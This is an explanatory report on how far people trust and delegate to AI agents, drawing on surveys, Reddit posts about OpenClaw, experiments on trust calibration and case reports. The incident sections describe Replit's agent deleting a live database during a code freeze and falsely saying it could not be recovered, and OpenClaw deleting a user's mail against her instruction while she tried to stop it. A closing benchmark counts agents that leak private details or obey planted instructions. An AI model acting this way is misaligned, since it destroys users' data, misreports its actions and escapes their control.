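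The score for communication doesn't conflict with the students' objection to the unapproved email, because the survey's task description covers drafting messages and doesn't mention sending them. The finance tasks include analysing accounts and adjusting budgets, but not paying a bill. The ranking of areas therefore depends on which five tasks represented each one. The survey also can't reliably rank individual tasks, because each received fewer than 60 ratings on average.

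The respondents were also unusually friendly to AI. All had used it, 61.9% had a positive attitude towards it, and more than half used a language model at least daily. By contrast, Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that half of Americans, and 48% of daily users, are worried about AI. People can be both positive and worried, but the public would probably delegate less than these respondents would. In a YouGov poll, only 28% of Americans would definitely or probably let AI negotiate the price of a major purchase without human oversight, and that was among the most acceptable tasks.

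### What went with more delegation

Wheeler and colleagues then estimated how people's wish to delegate varied with their other answers. Their model adjusts for the area of life, the task within it and the respondent's background, and holds the other ratings constant.

| Answer | Difference in wish to delegate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the agent, per point | +0.473 | 0.420 to 0.526 |
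| Wanting the AI to lead, per point | +0.200 | 0.140 to 0.260 |
| Having used AI for the task before | +0.164 | 0.075 to 0.253 |
| Expected savings, per point | +0.074 | 0.034 to 0.113 |
| Worry that life would be less fulfilling, per point | −0.077 | −0.120 to −0.034 |
| Privacy concern, per point | +0.003 | −0.036 to 0.043 |

All the ratings run from 1 to 5, so someone who trusted the agent completely would score about 1.9 points higher on delegation than someone who didn't trust it at all. The same comparison for worry about fulfilment gives a difference of only 0.3 points. A second model, which treats the five answers as ordered categories instead of numbers, gave the same pattern.

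These are correlations between answers that each person gave about one task within a few minutes. Everyone said how much they would delegate before rating their trust, so some may have chosen a trust rating to match. Wanting to delegate may also have led to earlier use, since people try AI first on the tasks they want to get rid of. The question about how far the AI should lead is so similar to the one about how much it should do that the link between them explains little. Finding out whether trust causes delegation would require changing people's trust and observing what they delegate.

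### Privacy and fulfilment as reasons to keep a task

Privacy concern was highest for mental health and finance, at 3.32 out of 5, and lowest for learning, at 2.34. But it was not independently associated with delegation, and the narrow interval suggests that too little data is not the reason.

Privacy may still matter to people's decisions. The model adjusts for the area of life, which removes any tendency for people to do finance tasks themselves because finance is private. It then compares people who rated similar tasks and trusted the agent equally. If privacy concern works by lowering trust, holding trust constant hides its effect. Suppose each extra point of privacy concern lowers trust by 0.3 points, and each point of trust adds 0.47 points to the wish to delegate. Each extra point of privacy concern would then reduce the wish to delegate by 0.14 points, but the model would estimate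 its separate effect as zero.

Experimental evidence suggests that privacy affects trust in this way. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 450 people tried an agent that spoke for them in a simulated group chat. They supplied real personal information, including some they didn't want others in the chat to know. They trusted the agent less and were less willing to use it when it had access to all of this information than when it had only what they were happy to share. An agent with full access could also reveal secrets in the chat, so people may have reacted to leaks they saw rather than to the access itself.

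Wheeler and colleagues also asked people who wanted little or no automation why, and concern about personal data was one of the answers they could choose. The published results don't include these answers, which would have been more direct evidence than the model.

Loss of fulfilment is a different kind of reason, because a better agent doesn't remove it. Someone may trust an agent to write a good journal entry and still want to write it themselves. Wheeler and colleagues call this the experiential value of taking part. So low autonomy doesn't always mean that someone undertrusts the agent. The bookkeeper would lose nothing she enjoys if an agent handled all sixty invoices, but she may want to plan her own holiday, however good the agent's itinerary is.

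The small coefficient is an average over all 45 tasks, including some that few people enjoy, such as packing lists and expense claims. Wheeler and colleagues did not test whether the association is stronger in some areas, so fulfilment may matter a lot for creative work and hardly at all for finance.

### How much oversight people asked for

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people prefer "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work while a person stays involved, oversees it or makes the final decision. Their analysis of people's written answers only partly supports this. Everyone who wanted at least a little automation described how the AI should do the task, and a researcher labelled 2,156 of these answers, often giving an answer several labels.

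People asked for help, suggestions or joint work in 66.2% of answers and for the AI to do the task itself in 48.0%. They asked for both in 25.6%, so in 22.4% they wanted the AI to do the task and didn't ask for assistance. They explicitly kept the right to review, approve, choose or override in only 8.8%. One wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

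Asking for assistance doesn't necessarily mean wanting to keep control. The codebook's example of an assistance request, "Help me check things and remind me", doesn't specify who decides what happens next. However, the 8.8% figure probably underestimates how many people want oversight, because the question didn't mention approval, some people may have taken it for granted, and some tasks, such as a recipe search, hardly need it.

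The main rating doesn't show how much autonomy people would give an AI, because it measures how much of a task the AI would do, not how much it may do before a person checks. Someone could hand over half the work on a budget and never check that half, or hand over all of it and approve every change. The ratings show that people wanted to share tasks. They rated their trust in a team of a person and an AI at 3.43 out of 5, compared with 3.02 for an AI agent alone, though they trusted a human worker almost as much as the team, at 3.41.

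People support limits more clearly when asked more directly about permissions. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* were generally comfortable with narrow, low-risk access, but wanted stricter limits on sensitive data, destructive actions and anything outside the task. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, when the agent had full access to personal information, people trusted it more if it asked only about messages that seemed sensitive than if it asked about every message. Those who got fewer requests also felt more in control and were better at spotting leaks.

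### How a language model read the Reddit posts

Ma and colleagues collected 1.1 million posts and comments, dated 31 January to 26 April 2026, that mentioned OpenClaw or one of its earlier names. A language model first screened them for first-person experience. In another pass, GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, picked one excerpt from each remaining post and labelled what the writer cared about (such as privacy or affordability), which part of the agent was involved, and whether the value was "met". The model also labelled a consequence for the writer in the 44,767 posts whose excerpts described one.

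Giving each post only one label per question loses information. If someone writes that the agent finished a report but used up a week's budget, the post counts as either a success or a cost, but not both.

In a sample of 400 posts, the model's labels matched the human coders' decisions 94.3% of the time for the value, 96.1% for the consequence and 99.4% for whether the value was met. These figures may overstate the model's accuracy, because the coders saw its label before deciding and a blank cell counted as agreement. A coder who paid no attention and left every cell blank would have agreed with the model every time. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) warns that people reviewing labels this way tend to confirm a plausible one that they might not have chosen themselves.

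The researchers also took the sample while they were still developing their categories, so it doesn't measure the error rate in the full collection. The model scored only 0.635 for values and 0.604 for consequences on a measure where 1 is perfect and rare categories count as much as common ones. Those scores may be lower because the measure treated differently worded corrections as separate categories. Still, readers can trust the figures for common categories more than those for rare ones.

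### How often users got what they valued

Across all 73,093 posts, the value was met in 54.6%. The rate varied widely with the consequence the writer described.

| Consequence | Posts | Value met |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved or lost | 5,332 | 76.1% |
| Whether the agent did the task well | 18,646 | 67.7% |
| Money and computing resources used | 6,955 | 34.7% |
| Effort of supervising the agent | 1,914 | 29.4% |
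| Exposure to risk | 1,026 | 10.7% |

A post labeled "risk" will almost always count as unmet by definition, because the label covers harm that a writer reported or clearly expected, and a value counts as unmet if something merely threatens it. People also have little reason to write about a risk that never worried them. The high share of unmet posts therefore doesn't show that OpenClaw harmed nine in ten users who took a risk. The 67.7% figure is more informative because its label covers both successes and failures, but it too describes what people chose to post.

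Much the same applies to supervision. Ma and colleagues sorted the values into six groups, and the rate for supervision was below half in all of them. They take this as a sign that supervision is a burden that comes with delegation itself. But the label covers monitoring effort and "babysitting", so it mostly applies to posts in which supervision was already a burden.

### Permissions, reach and oversight

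About a tenth of the posts mainly concerned security, privacy or another question about the agent's access, and the value was met in 44.4% of them. Writers in this group usually described access they had granted rather than damage they had suffered. One was "afraid to connect it to my company's data and tools". Another ran OpenClaw on a rented server to keep it away from personal files. Among the posts in this group about how well the agent did its task, the value was met in 76.4%. Ma and colleagues link these successes to limits that users had set beforehand.

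Ma and colleagues write that other users, who valued the agent's independence, "kept widening" its access. One was arranging a phone number for it and "access to a debit card with access to capital". This finding rests on one researcher's reading of 40 excerpts from that group. There is no count of how many users widened access and how many narrowed it, so the evidence doesn't show how common this choice is.

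In posts about approval gates or other points for human intervention, the value was met in 67.7% of cases, well above the overall rate. One user kept a single rule for outgoing messages, "nothing sends without a human", and left the rest to the agent. Complaints tended to be about badly placed requests. An agent on a Mac Mini kept asking its owner for permission to do things the owner had just told it to do. On another user's machine, which had no screen, the approval windows never appeared. Ma and colleagues therefore recommend that an approval should last within the scope the user gave it, and that requests should arrive through the channel the user already uses to talk to the agent. The first recommendation would reduce repeated prompts but could also create the overly broad standing rules found among Claude Code users.

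Autonomy also cost money. One user discovered they were "paying Sonnet rates for 48 heartbeats a day", meaning that the agent ran 48 times a day to check for scheduled work, using a paid Anthropic model each time. Nobody had asked for those checks individually, and an approval prompt for each would have made no sense. Ma and colleagues propose a spending limit that the agent can't exceed, which suits this problem better.

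### Stated wishes and reported use

The two studies differ most on costs. In the survey, expecting extra expenses was not significantly associated with delegation, and the median price people would pay for an automated task was $5 a month. Among OpenClaw users, money and resources were the second most common type of consequence reported. People answering a survey may not think of an agent that runs up a bill while idle. However, many OpenClaw users pay for each use of a model, so people with a flat subscription might complain less about costs.

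What people say about supervision also differs from what users report. Survey respondents thought their tasks needed a moderate amount of collaboration with the AI, averaging 3.24 out of 5, but they could say so without doing any of the work. OpenClaw users who wrote about the effort of watching and checking mostly wrote because it bothered them. People can sincerely want to stay involved and then find the work tiresome, so how much oversight they say they want may not predict how much they will do.

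The studies cover different people, so the survey respondents' reluctance to delegate finance and the debit card example don't together show that people grant agents more than they say they would. The survey's respondents liked AI more than most Americans do, but many OpenClaw users had gone further by installing an experimental agent in its first months. People who would never give an agent a debit card had less reason to post about OpenClaw. The same selection could explain why loss of fulfilment is not a theme in the Reddit study, since people who enjoy a task may never have handed it over. The study's list of values also has no category for fulfilment.

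The posts also don't represent users evenly. Ma and colleagues could not tell how many different people wrote them. Some may be advertising. Two of the excerpts they quote praise the same product and write its name in the same unusual way, "Run Lobster (OpenClaw)".

Neither study recorded anyone's settings. The survey is better evidence of which activities people want to keep doing themselves and why, while the posts are better evidence of problems that arise once an agent has access. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) comes closer to measuring the autonomy people grant, because it measures delegation by looking at the agents practitioners have configured on GitHub, a code-sharing site. A configuration shows that someone has built an agent into their work, but the agent may still have to ask before every step. Claude Code's usage records include approval settings, but not people's reasons for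 choosing them.

To measure directly the gap between what people say they would delegate and what they actually delegate, researchers would have to follow the same people over time. They could ask new users what they would let an agent do with their mail, files and money, then compare the answers with each person's settings a month later. If someone who wanted to approve every payment now lets the agent pay anything under 200 euros, the researchers could ask whether the agent had proved reliable or the approval prompts had become a nuisance.

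## Experiments on whether trust follows the agent's performance

Experiments can test whether people trust an agent more when it performs better, because the researchers know which results are correct. Surveys and online posts rarely record how well the agent did, so they can't show this. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making payments. Those who could not edit the agent's plans trusted the flawed ones about as often as the correct ones.

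### Trust in correct and flawed plans

The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation, so no real money moved. The researchers assigned each person at random to one of four groups. One group could edit the plan before the agent started. Another could check each action and approve it, comment on it or replace it. A third group could do both, and the last could do neither.

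Participants said whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome. They scored 1 for trusting a correct plan or distrusting a flawed one, and 0 otherwise. Their trust in the execution was scored similarly, against the actual result. Three of the six original plans were flawed, so a person who trusted all of them unedited would score 0.50 on average. The average score for plans was 0.50 or 0.51 in every group.

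The table covers the 63 people who could neither edit plans nor check actions. The trust figures follow from the published calibration scores.

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Result was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card debt | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set and change alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% |
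| Book a return flight | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a week in Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

On average, these people trusted 86% of the flawed plans and 87% of the correct ones. They would have done about as well at telling the two apart without reading the plans.

The calibration score for plans is rough, because it compares participants' answers about the outcome with the researchers' rating of the plan. It counts people who trusted the credit card plan as miscalibrated, although the agent usually completed that task. It also treats trust in the Japan plan as calibrated, although the agent then usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. But trust didn't follow the results any better, ranging only from 79% to 94% while the success rate ranged from 0% to 98%.

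People judged the agent somewhat more accurately after it had carried out the plan. In the currency task, every result in this group was wrong, and the share of people who trusted the agent fell from 89% before execution to 52% after. About half still accepted a result that was missing one of the two exchanges.

### Why people missed the flaws

The user in the currency task wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The plan listed both exchanges, with the right amounts and a confirmation after each, but put them under one main step. This agent took only one action for each main step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars.

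That plan includes everything in the request, so comparing the two won't reveal the flaw. To notice it, someone has to think about how the software will turn the text into actions. The tutorial had explained the rule about main steps, but participants had to remember it while reading a plan that looked tidy and complete. One participant wrote that the plans "look nice" and left no room for improvement.

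The repair plan ended with a harmless-looking extra step, sending the user the reservation number, but none of the agent's available actions matched it. In He and colleagues' example run, the agent submitted the repair request a second time.

They suggest that people trusted these plans because they looked plausible. That is likely, but the experiment had no clumsily written plans for comparison. All three flawed plans also belonged to the tasks that pilot participants had rated riskier, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of a flaw from that of risk. The result is still a reason to be cautious about plan approval in general. For instance, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but may not be rejecting the right ones.

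### When involvement helped and when it did harm

Editing helped with the currency plan. Among people who could edit it, 10% to 13% got both exchanges done correctly, compared with nobody in the other groups. Checking actions helped with the trip to Japan, where the plan was fine but the agent picked the wrong itinerary. The success rate was 22% or 23% with checking and 3% to 6% without. Even so, most people who could correct these mistakes didn't.

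Editing also damaged plans that had been correct. The alarm plan started with the top quality rating, 5, but its average rating fell to 4.3 in one editing group and 4.8 in the other. The agent then set the alarms correctly for 75% and 82% of people in those groups, compared with 95% and 89% in the groups that couldn't edit. Across all six tasks, success rates in the four groups ranged from 47% to 56%, with no reliable difference between them.

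Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and 114 of the 124 who could check actions intervened at least once. So this failure differs from approving permission prompts without reading them, because many people did supervise the agent but could not reliably tell where it needed help. They also found the work more demanding and felt less confident, without becoming better at judging the result.

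Experience with similar tools didn't help either. People who had used automatic assistants more tended to trust this agent more, but were slightly worse at judging whether its results were correct (a correlation of −0.20).

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model about two years old when the paper appeared. Even with a top-rated plan, it got the result wrong in 235 of 717 cases. Agents have improved greatly since, and many can revise a plan while they work, so these failure rates are a poor guide to current products. Users may still have trouble spotting flaws in plausible plans, since better models also write more convincing plans and make fewer mistakes for users to learn from.

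### How far beliefs move after a success or failure

In the procedure that He and colleagues describe, people didn't learn after each task whether the result was correct. Biswas and colleagues gave their 240 participants this feedback after every question. For each of ten questions per task, people chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next question right. The researchers had scripted the AI's answers so that 30% were right in grammar checking, 60% in travel planning and 90% in questions about images.

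Their benchmark treats a person's starting belief as if it came from a number of earlier answers, n₀. After answer number t, a Bayesian's belief should change by

(f − m) / (n₀ + t)

where f is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and m is the Bayesian belief before that answer. The researchers worked out n₀ by asking people in advance how one correct or one wrong answer would change their estimate.

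Suppose someone starts at 60% and n₀ is 4. If the first answer is correct, the Bayesian change is (1 − 0.60) / 5 = 0.08, so the belief should rise to 68%. If the first answer is wrong, the change is (0 − 0.60) / 5 = −0.12, so the belief should fall to 48%. Participants moved about 0.52 times as far as this benchmark, which would take this person to about 64% after a correct answer and about 54% after a wrong one.

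The gap grows over a series of answers. If the AI gets three of ten right, the Bayesian's estimate ends at 39%. Someone who adjusts their estimate 0.52 times as much at every step ends at 49%, well above the AI's true rate of 30%.

People may not have been as slow as this suggests. The benchmark depends on their answers to hypothetical questions, many of which were unusable or inconsistent. Random error in such a benchmark makes the measured response look weaker than it is. Biswas and colleagues also estimated one rate for successes and failures together, so the result doesn't show whether people react more strongly to a mistake than to a correct answer.

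### From belief to delegation, and from task to task

People delegated more when they thought the AI was more accurate, but this belief didn't fully determine how much they delegated. The estimates imply that a person who hands over half the questions when they think the AI is right 40% of the time would hand over about 67% if they thought it was right 80% of the time. People delegated less when they were more confident in their own ability. With belief in the AI unchanged, a 40-point rise in self-confidence would lower the same person's rate from 50% to about 35%.

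Slow updating therefore has a fairly small effect on any one decision. The ten-point gap in the example, between 39% and 49%, would raise the chance of delegating from 50% to about 55%. The effect adds up over hundreds of decisions, particularly if each mistake is serious.

Part of the carry-over between tasks may come from differences between people. People who ended one task with a higher opinion of the AI also started the next with a higher one, but optimists would show this pattern even if they learned nothing from the earlier task. When the researchers compared each person only with themselves, the link almost disappeared: ending one task 10 points higher went with starting the next only 0.4 points higher. This check probably understates carry-over, because an unusually high starting belief in the second task raises the belief at the end of that task but also makes the start of the third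 look low by comparison.

The random order of the tasks gives better evidence. People started a new task about 5 points higher if the AI had just been right 90% of the time rather than 30%, so experience carries over modestly. The effect may be larger in real use, because a user who moves an agent from a test inbox to a real one sees the same kind of task and has more reason to expect the same performance.

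### Giving up on an algorithm after it errs

Participants in that experiment seem to have reacted too little to what they saw, whereas older research found people reacting too much. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which about 2,400 people forecast how well business students had done or how many airline passengers each American state had. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the forecasts of a statistical model or those of a human, usually themselves.

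Before choosing, some people saw the model's forecasts next to the true results, some saw the human's, some saw both and some saw neither. The model was more accurate in every experiment, and in the airline task the human forecasters' errors were nearly twice as large. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. Even those who had seen it outperform the human chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform. This difference was statistically reliable in three of the four experiments that tested it.

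Seeing errors lowered confidence in the model far more consistently than in the human, even though the model's forecasts for the business students missed by about 22 percentiles on average and the human forecasts missed by about 27. Some loss of confidence in the model was still reasonable, because people may have expected it to be much more accurate.

Letting people slightly adjust a model's forecasts largely removed their reluctance to use it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) describes an experiment in which 288 people could use a model to predict students' test results, knowing that it missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, 32% chose to use it. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and they changed the forecasts by less than 5 percentiles on average. In a later experiment,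 the size of the permitted change hardly affected whether people chose the model.

People with this control also made more accurate forecasts, mainly because more of them used the model. That benefit depends on the model forecasting better than the person. An approval button might likewise make people more willing to use an unreliable agent, even if they rarely catch its mistakes. *Plan-Then-Execute* couldn't test this, because every participant had to use the agent.

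### What might reconcile aversion and overreliance

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. This preference isn't a mistake when the algorithm is the better judge, as it was in the forecasting experiments. Trusting 86% of flawed plans is clearer evidence of relying too much on a machine.

Much of the conflict goes away if people start with high expectations and lower them when they see errors. The 2015 experiments fit this pattern, since people who had seen no forecasts had more confidence in the model than in the human, and those who had seen the model perform had about equal confidence in both. Errors were also easy to see in those experiments because the true result appeared next to each forecast, whereas users in *Plan-Then-Execute* had to find the errors themselves.

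Trust also depends on the kind of task. Logg and colleagues cite studies in which people relied more on friends than on recommender systems for books, films and jokes, where a good answer depends on personal taste. Someone might therefore let an agent pay invoices but not choose a birthday present, without being inconsistent.

Biswas and colleagues found that people updated their beliefs slowly, which is harder to reconcile with the other findings, but a small change in belief can still reverse a choice. In the 2015 experiments, most people with equal confidence in the model and the human chose the human, so a modest loss of confidence in the model was enough to change the decision. Choosing the human also took participants little or no extra effort, whereas a bookkeeper who stops using her agent has to pay sixty invoices by hand. She may therefore keep using it after a mistake that would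 have led a participant to choose the human.

### What users can learn from experience

Users can learn only from errors they find out about. If the agent pays a forged invoice, the bank statement shows the right amount paid to a familiar name, so the bookkeeper counts the payment as a success and trusts the agent more. To recognize the error, she would need to see the account number next to the one she had used for that supplier before.

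She also needs to find out soon. The real plumber may not complain for a month, and by then the agent may have paid sixty more invoices the same way. A late complaint is harder to trace to a particular decision, and the agent may be running on a different model by then. Participants who got the correct answer within moments still seem to have adjusted slowly, so users with delayed feedback will probably do worse.

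The feedback also has to concern the task in question. Suppose the agent makes 95 payments to known suppliers, all correct, and 5 to new payees, 2 of them wrong. Its overall success rate is 98%, but for new payees it is 60%. A record that separates the two kinds of payment would give the bookkeeper a reason to drop the prompts for known suppliers and keep them for new payees, although five payments are too few for the 60% to be very reliable.

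## Users whose agents deleted their data

Two people who work in technology each watched an agent do useful work for days or weeks before it deleted data they had told it to leave alone. Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, reported in July 2025 that Replit's coding agent had wiped a database. Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, reported in February 2026 that OpenClaw had started clearing her inbox. The evidence for both cases is largely the users' own posts and screenshots, though Replit's chief executive confirmed the first.

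### A database wiped during a freeze

Lemkin was "vibe coding" an app, which means describing software in plain language and letting an agent write it. He spent about 100 hours on it, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. Tom's Hardware reports that he complained of the agent's unauthorized changes and invented data, but still seemed positive at the end of the eighth day. In a post of 18 July, reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*, he wrote that he was excited to get back to work "despite it constantly ignoring code freezes". By the end of that day, he and the agent had made the app's core pages much better, and then the agent deleted the database.

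Lemkin doesn't describe granting any new access before the incident. SaaStr explains that the app's development and live versions shared a database, which the team had not realised. An agent working on the development version could therefore delete live records.

To limit the agent, he relied on a "code and action freeze", which Fortune (2025) describes as a measure to prevent any changes to live systems. The freeze existed only as text. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters and adds that Replit's design made a true freeze impossible to enforce. During the freeze, the agent deleted the records of 1,206 executives and almost as many companies. Gizmodo reports that the agent later wrote that it had "panicked" when it found what looked like an empty database. Such an explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because a model produces it afterwards in response to a request.

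The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back, which was false. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. Gizmodo and a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* both report that the data was recovered, but Gizmodo credits Lemkin and Fast Company credits Replit.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" in a post carried by NDTV, and promised a refund and an investigation. Replit then separated the two databases and restricted the agent to the development one by default. It also added a planning mode in which the agent changes nothing, though SaaStr doubted that this would enforce a freeze. Lemkin kept using Replit, citing "mega improvements", according to SFist (2025). The separation gave him a better reason to stay than any apology from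 the agent, because it removed the access that had allowed the deletion.

### An inbox cleared after weeks of practice

Yue first used OpenClaw on what she called a toy inbox, with less important mail, and it worked well for weeks. Then she used it on her real inbox. In the posts that Willison quotes, she says she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but told it "don't action until I tell you to". The agent was already archiving old mail from other accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. So it had permission to act on some mailboxes, and only her instruction in the chat restricted it to suggestions in this one.

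Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had also removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files. This precaution, too, changed only what the model read. None of the reports describes a technical limit on deleting mail. OpenClaw's documentation of May 2026, three months later, states that commands run on the user's machine without approval prompts by default, and that this is intentional.

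Her agent ran on a Mac mini, a small desktop computer. Willison notes that people buy one just for OpenClaw so that it can't destroy their main computer, and then connect it to their private email anyway. The separate machine protects the files on their main computer but not their email.

Yue blamed compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the software replaces earlier parts with a summary. She wrote that her real inbox was large enough to trigger this and that the summary lost her instruction. When the agent later wrote "Yes, I remember. And I violated it", it was answering a question that had just repeated the rule, as the full exchange in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* shows. The reply therefore doesn't show that the agent still had the instruction while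 it was deleting her emails.

Compaction is a poor explanation for why she couldn't stop the agent, since her orders to stop were new. Her screenshots show that she sent four messages between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, first asking what it was doing and finally writing "STOP OPENCLAW", while the deletions continued. According to PC Gamer's *Meta AI safety director watched OpenClaw AI 'speedrun' deleting her inbox*, the single word "stop" would apparently have aborted the job. Tom's Hardware reports that this command is built into the software, so her longer messages probably reached the model as ordinary text, if they reached it in time. She ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes.

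TechCrunch could not independently verify any of this (*A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok*). Some retellings also described a larger loss than the agent had reported. The researcher Kate Crawford told a conference in March that the agent had deleted Yue's "entire inbox", according to Ahmed (2026), *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*. In its own message, the agent reported hundreds of emails, some moved to the trash and some only archived.

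The screenshots show Gmail commands, and Gmail keeps deleted messages in the trash for 30 days, according to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*, so Yue could probably have restored most of her mail. Neither her quoted posts nor the news reports mention whether she did, or whether she kept using OpenClaw.

### Why weeks of success told Yue so little

If Yue's explanation is right, the risk had two parts. Let c be the chance that a session triggers compaction, and f the chance that the agent then deletes mail without approval. The risk from this kind of failure is

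c × f

In the toy inbox, c was close to zero, so the agent would have behaved well for weeks whether f was 1% or 100%. The risk in the real inbox was roughly f, because c was close to one there. She had seen nothing that let her estimate f, and more weeks with the toy inbox would not have helped.

The stakes also rose, which would have justified more checking under the rule for when to check an action, even if the error rate had stayed the same. Yue later said she "got overconfident" because the routine had worked for so long. Like participants in the experiments, she carried her confidence from one setting to another, but her overconfidence was more understandable because the task looked identical.

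Lemkin made a somewhat different mistake. He relied on the agent to respect limits, even though he had evidence that it didn't. Its good work on his app was evidence of ability, but an agent can write better pages each day and still ignore every freeze.

After the incident, SaaStr advised giving agents minimal permissions at first and more as they prove reliable. Yue had more or less done that, but the advice works only if the trial includes whatever is likely to go wrong later. She could have copied several thousand old messages into a test account and let the agent work until compaction began, to test it on a job that size before risking mail she cared about.

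### What the users could have known

Lemkin knew that the agent ignored freezes, and he could have read about the rollback. He had no particular reason to suspect that the draft and live apps shared a database, though he could have found out by adding an invented record to the draft app and looking for it in the live one. Replit advertised itself as "the safest place for vibe coding", as TechTarget notes, and its chief executive thought such a deletion should never be possible. A user who isn't an engineer could reasonably expect the platform to keep test data and real data apart.

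Yue knew that her real inbox was much bigger. She also had access to general warnings. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, had said the tool was unfinished, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, and PC Gamer's writer had decided in January that it wasn't worth trying because of its security problems. The Replit case had been public for seven months.

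Tom's Hardware goes further, calling it almost guaranteed that the agent would forget an order given in the chat. That is easier to say in hindsight. Yue could not have predicted which sentence a summary would drop, or when, but she could have known that the agent was able to delete her mail and that her order was only a sentence in the chat.

### Instructions and enforced limits

A written instruction prevents a deletion only if the model still has the instruction, interprets it as the user meant it and follows it. An enforced limit doesn't depend on any of these. After the incident, OpenClaw wrote Yue's rule into a memory file, which, according to Tom's Hardware, effectively survives compaction. That helps the agent retain the rule but doesn't make the agent follow it. Replit's agent didn't follow its instructions despite eleven reminders.

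The table pairs instructions like those in the two cases with limits that software could enforce.

| Instruction | Enforced limit | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Delete nothing until I agree | A login that can read mail but not delete it | The agent can't delete even what the user approves |
| Show me the plan first | An approval prompt before every command | Time, and attention after many prompts |
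| Change nothing during the freeze | No connection to the live database | The agent can't repair live records |
| Stop what you are doing | A stop command that the software handles itself | Very little, but the user has to know the command |

Restricting an agent's access takes extra work, which helps explain why people prefer to give it instructions. Yue wanted the agent to delete mail eventually, so with a read-only login she would have had to delete the mail herself or change the login after each round of suggestions.

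By July 2026, OpenClaw's documentation listed settings that block all commands on the user's machine, allow only those on a list, or allow everything. Users could also turn off approval prompts or require them every time. A list can allow more than the user intends, as broad Python rules can in Claude Code. If it allows every use of a mail program, the agent may be able to delete email with the same program it uses to search.

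### A test of how often agents overstep

The Daily Star mentions another OpenClaw case, first reported by Bloomberg, in which the agent sent more than 500 unwanted messages from a software engineer's account. These three incidents can't show how common such failures are, because people rarely post about sessions in which nothing went wrong, and nobody has counted them.

*Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, September 2026) does give rates, though for staged situations. It compares OpenClaw with Fo, a personal assistant made by Wajo. The researchers all work for Wajo, which also designed the tasks and the grading, so the company had an interest in the result.

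The tasks took place in a simulated world of shops, clinics, landlords and friends, with a simulated user who answered the agent's questions. Sixty of the tasks contained a trap. In one type, the user says something like "see what Dana thinks" about a draft they haven't approved, and the agent should ask before sending it. Each trap had a matching task in which the action was right, so an agent couldn't score well overall by refusing everything.

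Olieslagers and colleagues counted an agent as keeping the user's trust in a run if it did nothing the user had not agreed to. Violations included contacting someone without permission, passing private details to people who didn't need them, spending more than the user had approved, obeying instructions planted in a message, and claiming something without a source. Apart from false claims, only completed actions counted, so an agent that tried to send an unapproved email still passed if its software held the message back. The study therefore measured whether agents stayed within what the user had authorized, not whether anyone expected them to.

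| | OpenClaw | Fo |
|---|---|---|
| Trap runs without a violation | 128 of 174 (74%) | 162 of 172 (94%) |
| Violations that Wajo judged clearly harmful | 15 | 0 |
| Runs in which the agent rightly went ahead | 401 of 438 (92%) | 394 of 432 (91%) |
| Errands completed | 131 of 312 (42%) | 220 of 309 (71%) |

Fo went ahead about as often as OpenClaw when it should have, so its 94% did not come from holding back. OpenClaw did worst with private details, which it passed on in 18 of 43 runs, compared with 4 of 44 for Fo. Wajo's staff, who could not settle disputable cases neutrally, said a careful reader could dispute 30 of OpenClaw's 46 violations. The 74% therefore depends a good deal on how strictly one reads the rules.

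Wajo ran OpenClaw as installed, with fewer tools than Fo had, which caused some of OpenClaw's failures to complete errands. Wajo also wrote the test and knew what kinds of trap it was building Fo to avoid. Outsiders can't yet repeat the comparison because Wajo has only announced plans to release the tasks. The 20-point gap is large, but an independent test might well find a smaller one.

The experiment also showed that an agent can record an instruction and still break it. Wajo ran Fo with and without its guardrails, the checks that can hold or edit a message before it is sent. In one task, the user asked the agent never to copy his wife on emails to suppliers. Without guardrails, Fo recorded the rule on her contact card but copied her anyway in all three runs. With guardrails, Fo left her off every time, as did OpenClaw.

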